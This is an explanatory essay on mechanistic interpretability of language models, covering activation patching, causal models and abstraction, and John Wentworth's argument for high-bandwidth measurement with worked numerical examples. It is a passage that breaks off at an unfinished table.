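# High-bandwidth measurement of neural network internals as a route to causal models of their behaviour

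## What can be measured inside a network, and what a causal model of it is

High-bandwidth measurement of a neural network means recording or changing very many of its internal values in a single experiment. Researchers hope that such measurements will lead to a causal model, an account of which internal quantities produce which others, good enough to predict the effect of changing one of them. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

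Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that an experimenter can observe everything inside a neural network, run it on any input and modify its internals, all quickly and at low cost. Nobody can do this with a brain or an economy. It is much less clear how to use this access to explain the network's behaviour.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its dimensions are small. The figures here come from *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026).

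The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. To this it adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum passes through 12 blocks, one after another.

Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every layer as taking the token's current vector as input, computing something from it, and adding the result back in. The paper calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and layers can affect one another only through it.

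An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information between tokens. At each position, a head computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, uses them to mix information from those tokens' residual streams, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head could move information about the Colosseum to the last word.

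The MLP layer treats each token separately. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, and neuron j computes

a_j = σ(w_j · x + b_j)

where x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, w_j and b_j are numbers that training has fixed, and σ is a curve that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero. The layer multiplies each a_j by a vector of output weights for that neuron and adds the total to the stream. After the last block the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

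An activation is any intermediate number that the network computes while processing one input, such as a neuron's output, an entry of the residual stream or an attention weight. The learned weights stay the same from one input to the next. A component is a part of the architecture, such as a neuron, a head or a layer.

### What a recording contains

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, so recording all of them gives 36,864 values per token, or 36,864,000 for a 1,000-token text. That excludes the residual stream, which adds 768 values per token at each depth where it is recorded, and the attention weights, which add 500,500 values per head for the same text. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also multiplies layers by MLP width, which gives 2,293,760 values per token for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with its 80 layers of 28,672 neurons.

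Storing activations is inconvenient at this scale. Gurnee and colleagues compared every neuron in one GPT-2 model with every neuron in four others over 100 million tokens, and processed the activations as a stream instead of saving them. They estimated that storing the activations of two models would take 36 petabytes, which appears to be a mistake for terabytes. Two models the size of GPT-2 medium together have 196,608 neurons, so the recording would hold about 20 trillion numbers, or 39 terabytes at two bytes each. A well-equipped laboratory could store that much data, but interpreting it would be harder.

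Activation patching, the usual causal experiment for finding which components matter to a behaviour, copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and the experimenter measures how much the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as one number, typically between 0 (the patch did nothing) and 1 (the patch fully restored the behaviour). Researchers normally repeat the experiment across many components, but each patch still yields one number. Experimenters tend not to keep the later activations, although the patched run recomputes all of them.

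Measurement breadth is the number of distinct internal variables that one experiment records or perturbs. A full neuron recording of GPT-2 small has a breadth of at least 36,864 per token. A single-neuron patch perturbs one variable and usually records none.

### A causal model with four variables

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the 1920s, and especially to the biologist Sewall Wright. For neural networks, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model without using probability. The model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others.

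Take a chain in which an input X produces H1, H1 produces H2, and H2 produces an output Y:

- H1 = 2 × X
- H2 = H1 + 1
- Y = 3 × H2

One can think of H1 and H2 as activations in two successive layers. If X is 1, then H1 is 2, H2 is 3 and Y is 9.

An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and lets the rest of the computation run. If we set H2 to 5 while X is 1, Y becomes 15, but H1 stays at 2 because the computation does not run backwards. If we instead observe that H2 is 5 without intervening, we can infer that H1 was 4 and X was 2. A causal model must correctly predict the results of interventions as well as support inferences from observations, while a table of correlations only helps with the latter.

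Suppose H1 also determines a variable S = H1 + 4, which nothing else in the system uses. When X is 1, S is 6 and Y is 9. When X is 4, S is 12 and Y is 27. Setting S to 12 while X is 1 leaves Y at 9, because S does not affect Y. But someone who recorded only S and Y would find that they always rise and fall together, and might well take S for a cause of Y. H1 is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together although neither affects the other.

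If the observer also records H1, S gives no further information about Y, so H1 screens off S from Y. In general, a set of variables screens off A from B if A gives no further information about B once the values in the set are known. On the chain itself, H1 also screens off X from H2.

The rules in this example, however, are deterministic and lose no information, so S and H1 determine each other. S therefore also screens off H1 from Y, and we cannot tell from a recording which of the two causes Y. In a noisy system, S would be an imperfect copy of H1, and a recording could distinguish them. Networks are mostly deterministic, so they have the same problem, though it is somewhat less severe where a layer discards information.

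### One patching run, with numbers

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces an activation with its value from another run of the same network. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, with one activation overwritten by its value from the clean run.

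On the chain, let X be 4 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run.

| Run | X | H1 | H2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Patched at H1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| Patched at H2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 27 |

The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(Y patched − Y corrupted) / (Y clean − Y corrupted) = (27 − 9) / (27 − 9) = 1

Both patches score 1, so each variable on its own carries everything that distinguishes the two inputs. The scores do not show how H1 and H2 relate, but the middle columns show that patching H1 changes H2 from 3 to 9, while patching H2 leaves H1 unchanged. In a real network, the order of the layers determines which components could affect which others, but not whether they do so on a given input.

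Scores between 0 and 1 arise when information can reach the output by more than one path, as it generally can in a transformer because of the residual stream. Suppose the output also depends directly on the input, so that Y = 3 × H2 + X. The clean run now gives 31 and the corrupted run 10. Patching H1 gives 28, because X is still 1, so the score is (28 − 10)/(31 − 10) = 18/21, or about 0.86.

In a language model, Y is usually the difference between two logits, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with the Colosseum prompt. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence would locate where the model represents the language of the text, while activations from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles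 the landmark. Components whose activations are the same on both prompts do not show up, however important they are. This makes patching more selective than ablation, the older technique of setting activations to zero, which disturbs everything an activation contributes to.

The direction of copying also determines what the experiment tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones they replace are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it.

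### The exact model and the smaller one

In one sense, a network is already a causal model, with every activation as a variable and every step of the computation as a mechanism. The equations are known, and running the patched network gives the exact effect of any intervention. Geiger and colleagues write that "we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model."

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox". Anyone can trace the arithmetic that led to an output, but doing so does not answer questions such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. The exact model of GPT-2 small has 124,439,808 parameters, too many for anyone to reason with. Researchers therefore want a high-level causal model, which has far fewer variables than the network but still predicts the effects of changing them. Sharkey and colleagues set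 a practical standard for understanding a network, by which a person can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a network with three hidden neurons that correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two inputs to get P, then adds the third. On the inputs 1, 3, 5, this model gives P = 4 and an output of 9; on 4, 5, 6, it gives P = 9 and an output of 15. If the second value of P replaces the first in the calculation on 1, 3, 5, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the network, at the neuron that supposedly carries P, and checks whether the output is 14. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such agreement justifies calling the hypothesised model a correct simplification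 of the network.

The hypothesis about P came from a person, and it is hard to see how a larger recording would have replaced that step. The exact model generates the recording, so anyone with the weights and the text can recompute all 36,864,000 neuron values for a 1,000-token text. The values are useful because they show which parts of the mechanism are used on real text, which the weights alone do not reveal, but they do not specify which variables a causal model should have.

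Even the four-variable chain leaves that choice open. One could drop both middle variables and write Y = 6 × X + 3, or keep H2 and write H2 = 2 × X + 1 and Y = 3 × H2. Both versions fit every recording the chain could produce, so more data would not decide between them. The shorter version cannot predict the effect of setting H2, and whether that is a defect depends on what its user wants to do.

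In a real network, the candidates themselves are uncertain. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads, the obvious candidates, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of cats and to images of cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, where a feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers propose as a unit of meaning. Each feature would then be spread over many neurons that also take part in many other features.

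The residual stream shows this problem most clearly. Elhage and colleagues observe that, leaving aside the rescaling step, one could rotate the whole stream and the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behaviour. The rotated network would have different numbers in its residual stream but the same neuron activations, attention weights and outputs. Two recordings of the stream could therefore differ in nearly every entry even though the networks did the same thing, and a researcher could not tell from the recordings which coordinates were the right ones. Choosing between such descriptions requires an added assumption. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time.

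Good access to a network's internals is useful once somebody has proposed a smaller model of it. Geiger and colleagues note that experimenters can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables of a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather or brains. A proposed simplification of a network therefore has to hold up in experiments that nobody has been able to run on the weather.

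## The argument for measuring many things at once

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued for measuring many things at once in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), an essay about experiments in general that mentions neural networks only in passing. He thinks experimenters are usually wrong about what their experiments measure, and are more likely to find out if they record many other things at the same time.

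### Two laws of experiment design

Wentworth once worked as a data scientist at a startup that wanted more visitors to sign up. The company ran A/B tests, which show different users different versions of a page, and occasionally found a change that moved click-through rates by about 10%. Later, while trying to explain an oddity in the daily sign-up numbers, he searched the server logs and found that the site slowed down badly several times a day, when traffic was heavy. He writes that a delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30% and delays of several seconds cut it by more than 80%, though he admits in a footnote that he invented these figures and remembers only that the effect was far larger than anything else the company had seen.

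The delays also explained some of the test results. For example, when the company swapped the order of two screens, users might see an extra screen before the slow one, which made the wait less noticeable. The company had concluded that users cared more about one screen's content than the other's. Its statistics were also wrong, because they treated each user's clicks as independent of other users' clicks, when a slow server drove away many users at once.

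Wentworth says most of the experiments he has run turned out like this. His First Law of Experiment Design is that you are not measuring what you think you are measuring. His Second Law is that if you measure enough different things, you might work out what you are actually measuring.

Wentworth mainly objects to what he calls one-bit experiments, which answer a yes/no question such as whether one diet makes mice lighter than another. Such an experiment yields at most one bit of information, and he thinks it usually yields almost none about the intended question, because the result depends on something the experimenter never considered. He adds that when experimenters understand a system well enough to be sure what they are measuring, they can usually predict the result, so they learn almost nothing from it.

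That last step seems too quick. Random assignment makes it fairly clear what a large drug trial measures, yet companies regularly pay for trials that fail. The First Law is better read as a warning about systems that nobody understands well, such as trained neural networks.

Activation patching, as researchers usually report it, gives close to one bit of information per experiment. Suppose an experimenter copies an attention head's output from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in", and the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome". The head may carry the landmark's location or only the information that the text is about France, and the score could be the same in both cases. The patched run also computes logits for the other 50,255 tokens, so the experimenter could check with almost no extra computation whether "Lyon" and "French" rose as well.

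### How well the examples fit

Wentworth illustrates the Second Law with a story that Richard Feynman (1974) told in *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at Caltech. An experimenter wanted to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept going to the door where the food had been the time before. He painted the doors to look alike, used chemicals to change the smell, and covered the corridor so that they could not see the laboratory. The rats still found the door. He finally discovered that they were recognising it by the sound of the floor, and he could stop them only by laying the corridor on sand. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* traces the anecdote to a forgotten research programme on "floor cues" at the University of Michigan.

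The rat experiments are a good example of the First Law but a poor one of the Second, because the experimenter did not record many things at once. He removed one suspected cue at a time and checked whether the rats could still find the door, so each experiment gave one bit of information. This worked because a rat has only a few senses to check.

The server logs fit the Second Law much better, because they contained the answer even though nobody had designed an experiment to look for it. But they showed only that slow responses and lost sign-ups occurred together, during traffic spikes. People who arrive in a spike may differ from other visitors, for example because they followed a popular link out of curiosity and never intended to sign up. To rule this out, the company would have had to slow the site for a random half of its users and compare the two groups. That would also be a one-bit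 experiment, but a useful one, because by then the company would have known what to test.

Wentworth also predicts from the two laws that a lack of new measuring instruments, especially those that produce a lot of information, should hold back science more often than a lack of individual experiments. He compares Edward Jenner's trial of the first vaccine, which was not followed by another vaccine for almost a century, with Louis Pasteur's work with a microscope, which led to several in quick succession. He suggests that a lack of interpretability tools might be a major bottleneck in machine learning.

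He gives this prediction one sentence, and the history is a weak test of it. Pasteur had better chemistry and better laboratories than Jenner, as well as a better microscope, so the comparison is confounded in the way Wentworth warns about. A fair test would also count discoveries that began with a simple experiment on ordinary equipment.

### A few variables that screen off the rest

An earlier Wentworth essay, *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021), is more specific about what a researcher should look for in this data. He imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. Billions of things could matter, including the phase of the moon. After some trial and error, they find that the sled reaches the same speed every time if they keep about a dozen variables fixed, such as its weight and the angle of the slope.

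Such a controlled result shows that nothing else in the world, including the moon, affects the sled's speed once those dozen variables are set, even though the result may look useless for real sleds on real hills. In the terms used earlier, those variables screen off the rest of the world from the sled's speed.

Information theory expresses the reasoning in one line. Let Y be the speed, recorded to a fixed number of digits, C the dozen controlled variables and Z anything else. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known, and I(Y; Z | C) is the information that Z then adds about Y. It is always true that

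0 ≤ I(Y; Z | C) ≤ H(Y | C)

If C determines Y exactly, H(Y | C) is zero, so Z adds no information about Y once C is known. The scientists can therefore dismiss Z without measuring it or even thinking of it. The argument also works approximately. If they can predict the speed to within 1%, everything they left out can affect only that last 1%.

Wentworth accepts that everything may be connected to everything else. If a biologist disables one gene in a cell, the levels of most of its proteins may change measurably. But most pairs of proteins do not interact directly, so each protein's level depends on the others only through its immediate neighbours. The task is to find those neighbours, and he claims that across the sciences a small set of variables is usually enough.

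One weakness, which Wentworth points out, is that the scientists may have kept something constant by accident. If they only test sleds at normal air pressure, they will not discover that pressure matters. He replies that a condition which never varies between laboratories probably does not vary much outside them either. This is less reassuring for neural networks, because researchers want causal models partly to predict what a network will do on inputs unlike any they have tried.

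The sled example also obscures the difference between prediction and causation. The scientists intervened by setting the dozen variables by hand. Someone who only watched sleds might find variables that predict the speed perfectly without affecting it, just as S predicted Y in the earlier four-variable example. Wentworth acknowledged in a comment that parts of the essay should have distinguished variables that are enough to predict an outcome from variables that would produce it if someone set them.

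A set of variables that screens off everything else is easy to find in a transformer. After the last block of GPT-2 small, the 768 values of the residual stream at the final token determine every next-token logit. This follows from the architecture and does not explain how the model computed those values. Finding such a set is more interesting when it is much smaller, or when it sits early enough in the network to divide the computation into parts that people can study separately.

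### Wentworth's proposal for interpretability, and Shah's reply

Wentworth applied these ideas to neural networks in a December 2023 comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). He called the comment a rant that he might not endorse on reflection. He wrote that interpretability researchers should look for a fairly small set of variables that determines some other variable almost exactly or, as a slightly weaker result, screens off one part of the network from the rest. He suggested 99% precision as an everyday standard, and much higher precision where a lot of information is involved.

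This proposal is attractive because it allows progress before anyone has worked out a full mechanism. Suppose researchers found that five quantities, computed halfway through GPT-2 small, carried all the information about a landmark that the later layers use. Even without knowing how the earlier layers computed these quantities or what the later layers did with them, researchers could study the two halves separately and rule out any explanation in which other information about the landmark reached the output. Wentworth thinks such results could build up even on large models, since none of them requires understanding a whole piece of the network first.

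Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the field was already doing this. Researchers who look for circuits are trying to find a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour, and those who use sparse autoencoders are looking for descriptions with few active features. According to Shah, the obstacle is accuracy, because researchers cannot recover 99% of the model's performance, even on one piece of its behaviour, with an explanation that leaves out most of the network.

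Wentworth replied that researchers should keep working on whatever the explanation misses until they reach 99%, as he thinks other sciences do. Shah said that people had tried this with existing methods and ended up including a large fraction of the model in the explanation. He suspected that better methods would not solve the problem, because the networks themselves are messy at that level of precision. Wentworth blamed primitive methods and expected better ones to solve it.

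Neither of them had evidence that could settle this. A small set of variables could exist even if a method fails to find it, and success in other sciences does not show that a language model has such a set. Shah's point about existing practice is harder to answer. Thomas Kwa, who also commented, could not see which new experiments Wentworth's approach required. Lucius Bushnaq did see a difference, because a sparse autoencoder usually describes a layer with more variables than the layer has, whereas Wentworth wanted fewer.

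Shah also doubted that interpretability needs to reach 99% to be useful. Whether it does depends on the use. A rough account of which features matter may be enough to improve a classifier, but not to rule out a rare dangerous behaviour, which could lie entirely within the missing 1%.

### Chance correlations

In a review of Wentworth's 2022 essay, Srdjan Miletic objected that the more variables you measure, the more of them will correlate with the outcome by chance. Recordings of a neural network contain enough variables to make this a serious problem.

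Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons in GPT-2 small respond differently to true and false statements, and tests each one at a threshold of 1%. By definition, a neuron with no real relationship to truth passes such a test 1% of the time. If none of the neurons had any relationship to truth, the expected number of false hits would be

36,864 × 0.01 = 368.64

or about 369. If 20 neurons did have a real relationship and all of them passed, the researcher would have a list of about 388 neurons, of which 95% were there by chance. Looking for relationships between neurons is worse still. There are about 679 million pairs, so the same threshold would produce roughly 6.8 million false hits.

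In medicine or psychology this is a good reason not to search large datasets, since a second study to check the results may cost too much. With a neural network the second study is nearly free. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists this unlimited ability to experiment as one reason to expect progress. If the researcher runs the model on new statements and tests only the 388 neurons that passed, about 4 of the 368 false hits should pass again. A third round would probably remove those too.

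The new inputs must be independent. Words from the same text share a topic and a style, so 1,000 tokens from one article are not 1,000 separate observations. A test that counts them as separate can let through far more than 1% of irrelevant neurons. Wentworth's startup made the same mistake when it treated its users' clicks as independent.

Repeating the test also doesn't rule out confounders. If the false statements in the researcher's collection tend to be longer than the true ones, a neuron that responds to length will pass every round, even with fresh statements from the same source, because its correlation with falsehood is real. To catch this, the researcher would have to suspect length and then find statements in which length and truth vary independently. A wide recording could help if it showed that the neurons on the list also respond to length in texts that have nothing to do with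 truth.

### From unforeseen causes to a causal model

The most defensible part of Wentworth's case is that measuring many things at once can reveal causes nobody had thought to look for. This requires only that the recording includes the relevant variable and that somebody notices it. The latency story shows how this can happen, and it is more practical in neural networks than almost anywhere else because measurements are easy to repeat.

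Wentworth's 2022 essay also makes a stronger claim, that modern work on causality, such as Judea Pearl's, largely solves the problem of confounders if we measure enough. Correlations among three or more variables can sometimes show which causes which, and he says that more variables make this easier. But the inference depends on formal conditions that recording more variables does not by itself satisfy, and mostly deterministic networks fit those conditions badly. In the discussion under the essay, he argued more modestly that the hard step is finding the handful of directly relevant variables, and that experimenting on them is then relatively easy. On that account, recording many variables helps researchers choose their interventions but does not remove the need to intervene.

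In a neural network, the stronger claim would have to be about the high-level causal model. Its variables may be combinations of many activations, and the number of possible combinations is unlimited. Wentworth says we can often infer such hidden variables with enough measurements, but he gives no procedure for doing so in a network.

He has since put more weight on this difficulty. In *What makes a good measurement device*, he considers a plan to automate interpretability by training a network to imitate people's explanations of other networks. He compares it to building a thermometer by having people touch things and report how hot they feel. A real thermometer is useful because a single number predicts which of two objects will cool when they touch, and somebody had to discover that regularity before an instrument could use it. The thermometer gives far less information than the "firehose"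 he recommended in 2022. The two positions are compatible if scientists need a lot of data to find the right quantity to measure, but very little once they have found it.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* goes further. He now regards our poor understanding of abstraction (how a few quantities can summarise a complicated system) as a bottleneck for interpretability, and he doubts that trial and error works well without a theory to narrow the search. His example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion, until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what the gas will do. A recording of every molecule would contain all three quantities, but nothing in it would distinguish them from the countless others one could calculate.

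He still wants to look inside networks. He would like to train different networks on data from the physical world and see what they all come to represent, ideally without knowing beforehand what that is. He describes this line of work as wide open. In November 2025 he also criticised attempts to build networks that are interpretable from the start. He argued that if a researcher guesses wrongly about which concepts a network should use, the result is just a mess, which gives the researcher one bit of information, that the guess was wrong, and little help in making a better one.

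A researcher who worked on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, 2025), a study of transformers trained with most of their connections removed, replied that sparse autoencoders rest on a crude guess, yet the features they find seem closer to the right variables than single neurons are. The researcher added that requiring the connections to be sparse as well had improved the results further. If so, researchers can start with a rough guess and use the feedback it provides to improve it, without first completing a theory of abstraction.

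Another reader described spending several months training a small model of bacterial DNA to have neurons that people could interpret. The reader had hoped for one neuron for each of two known DNA patterns, both 22 base pairs long, but found groups of neurons that each responded to a single position within a pattern. A picture of how similar the model's activations were to one another helped most, because it assumed nothing about what the features would be and revealed a structure the reader had not expected. The picture only recorded activations, so someone would have to change them to find out whether the model uses that structure.

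## What recordings, interventions and weights can each establish

Wentworth's stronger claim, that enough measurements largely solve the problem of confounders, relies on causal discovery, a branch of statistics that tries to infer which variables affect which without intervening on them. Researchers can record everything inside a neural network, which helps, but most causal discovery tests need randomness, and networks have none of their own. Interventions avoid this problem, although several incompatible accounts of a network can pass the same intervention tests.

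### From correlations to causes

Suppose A affects B and B affects C, with some random noise at each step:

- A = e1
- B = A + e2
- C = B + e3

The noise terms are independent and each has variance 1, so A has variance 1, B has 2 and C has 3. The covariance of A and C is 1, so their correlation is 1/√(1 × 3), or about 0.58. This correlation alone does not show that A affects C, since C might affect A, or something else might affect both.

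The partial correlation of A and C given B measures how strongly A and C still vary together among cases with the same B. If r_AC is the correlation of A and C, and so on, it equals

(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

In the chain, r_AB is 0.71 and r_BC is 0.82. Their product, 0.58, equals r_AC, so the partial correlation between A and C given B is 0, and B screens off A from C.

Now suppose that A and C are separate causes of B, so that B = A + C + e2. Statisticians call B a collider. A and C have a correlation of 0, but their partial correlation given B is −0.5. If B is large and A is small, C is probably large, so conditioning on B creates a correlation between two unrelated variables.

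In a fork, B affects both A and C. Let B have variance 2, let A be B/2 plus noise of variance 1/2, and let C be B plus noise of variance 1. Every variance and correlation is then the same as in the chain.

| Structure | Correlation of A and C | Partial correlation given B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | 0.58 | 0 |
| Fork, A ← B → C | 0.58 | 0 |
| Collider, A → B ← C | 0 | −0.5 |

If the noise is normally distributed, the chain and the fork generate data with exactly the same distribution, so no sample is large enough to tell them apart. An intervention can, because raising A by 1 raises C by 1 in the chain and leaves C unchanged in the fork.

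Causal discovery algorithms apply tests like these to many variables. A typical algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that some set of the others screens off from each other. It uses the colliders it finds to direct some of the remaining links and leaves the rest undirected.

The results depend on two assumptions, one of which is that there are no hidden confounders. If something unrecorded affects both A and C, they stay correlated whatever else the researcher holds fixed, and the algorithm wrongly links them.

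The other is the no-cancellation assumption, that variables are independent only where the causal graph makes them so. Suppose A affects C through B, as in the chain, and also directly with the opposite sign, so that C = B − A + e3. The two effects cancel, so A and C have a correlation of 0, but their partial correlation given B is −0.58. A collider at B would produce the same pattern, so the algorithm would conclude that C causes B, when in fact B causes C. Texts on causal discovery call this assumption faithfulness, but in interpretability that word means how well an explanation predicts what a network does.

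### Recording every activation

A complete recording of a network rules out hidden confounders, because any common cause of two activations is either part of the input or an earlier activation. The order of the layers also settles most questions about the direction of causation. If A comes from an earlier layer than B, then B cannot have affected A. This rules out a fork, in which B affects both A and a third activation C, but still allows a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C.

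In the chain, the noise e2 made B vary even when A stayed the same. A standard language model has no such noise once it is trained, because it computes its activations deterministically. The randomness in a chatbot's replies comes from how the software picks each token after the model has computed the probabilities. The activations therefore vary only when the input does.

Without e2, the chain has B = A. The correlation of A and B is then 1, and both have the same correlation with C, 0.71. The formula for the partial correlation gives

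(0.71 − 1 × 0.71) / √((1 − 1)(1 − 0.5)) = 0/0

The test is undefined, because A never varies while B stays fixed.

The same problem arises in networks even without exact copies. Before the curve σ is applied, each of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small MLP layer is a weighted sum of the same 768 residual-stream values, plus a constant. Any 768 neurons with linearly independent weights therefore determine the stream, and with it the other 2,304 neurons. If a researcher holds those 768 values fixed, the rest of the layer can't vary, so there is nothing left to test.

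If the researcher held only a few activations fixed, most tests would be well defined. But any activation left out could again confound them, which is the problem a complete recording should have solved.

Exact relationships also break the no-cancellation assumption. If B = A and C = B + e3, B gives no more information about C once we know A. An algorithm would remove the link between B and C, even though B is the only variable that affects C directly.

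In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) criticised training sparse autoencoders only on recorded activations, which he compared to doing science without experiments. A questioner objected afterwards that observational data is as good as interventional data when researchers have observed every variable, and Geiger did not accept this. The objection is close to a textbook result, but that result requires cases in which the suspected cause varies while its confounders stay the same. If a researcher adjusts for all the earlier activations that feed into a neuron, there are no such cases, because those activations determine the neuron's value.

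### A unit and its copy

Suppose a network has one input x and two units, A = x and B = x, and its output is 2A + 0B. Only A affects the output, but A and B are equal in every recording, and the output is twice either of them. However many inputs we record, the recordings will fit any two weights that add up to 2, such as 0 and 2 or 5 and −3.

One intervention is enough to find the weights of A and B. When x is 1, the output is 2. Raising A from 1 to 3 then raises the output from 2 to 6, so A has a weight of 2, which leaves 0 for B. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each unit, is also 2 for A and 0 for B. Anyone with the model can read the weights directly.

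If B were only nearly a copy of A, enough recordings could separate the two. Suppose A has a standard deviation of 1 and B differs from it by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01. If other parts of the network also affect the output, the error in the estimated weights is about 100 times as large as for two unrelated units, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 10,000 times as much data. A single intervention takes the same amount of work as before.

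Gradients and weights are less conclusive in a deep network than in this one. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, for one particular input. If a later unit computes max(0, A − 5), its gradient with respect to A is 0 when A is 1, yet setting A to 8 raises that unit to 3. The weights give the direct effect of one layer on the next, but the effect on later layers depends on every nonlinear step in between. In general, working out from the weights what changing A would do requires running the network with A changed, which is the intervention itself. Interventions can mislead too, for instance when later components compensate for the one the experimenter disabled.

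The copied unit also shows the weakness of probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe on B would recover x perfectly, although the output does not depend on B. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would think the pond represents the word. They use a definition from the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. On this definition, A is a direct cause of the output and B is not.

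### Pearl's hierarchy

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) extend the case for interventions into a general rule based on Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of causal questions. Under this rule, evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher level. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

- Associational: do the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse? If they do, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
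- Interventional: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? If it does, the change affects refusal under the conditions tested. The researcher has not shown that this is the only mechanism, or that the result would hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.
- Counterfactual: for one prompt on which a jailbreak worked, what change in the activations would have made the model refuse? An answer applies to that run and need not carry over to other prompts.

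In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Some papers reported a patching result as the discovery of "the" circuit for a behaviour, when patching had shown only that changing those components was enough to change the output. The count depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, which not every researcher intends. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

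They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for individual activations. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice in identical circumstances. The absence of noise, which makes the statistical tests fail, also makes this comparison exact.

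The same difficulty arises when the claim is about a concept. To find out what a model would have done if it had classified a request as harmful, a researcher has to know which activations encode that classification and what values to give them.

### Matching a small model to a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define causal abstraction by way of an alignment, which assigns each variable in the high-level model a group of variables in the network and a function τ that translates their values. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

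τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher first translates the input and the intervention, then runs the high-level model. The two results must agree. The definition must include the alignment because exact agreement between two models does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

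Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". The inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network computes

- H1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- H2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2
- score = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The network answers "true" when the score is positive, which is correct for all four inputs. One hypothesis is that H1 carries P and H2 carries Q. To test it, the experimenter runs the network on a base input where P is false and Q is true, and copies in H1 from a source input where both are true. This is activation patching, which this literature calls an interchange intervention. If H1 carries P, the network should now answer "true".

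| Run | H1 | H2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
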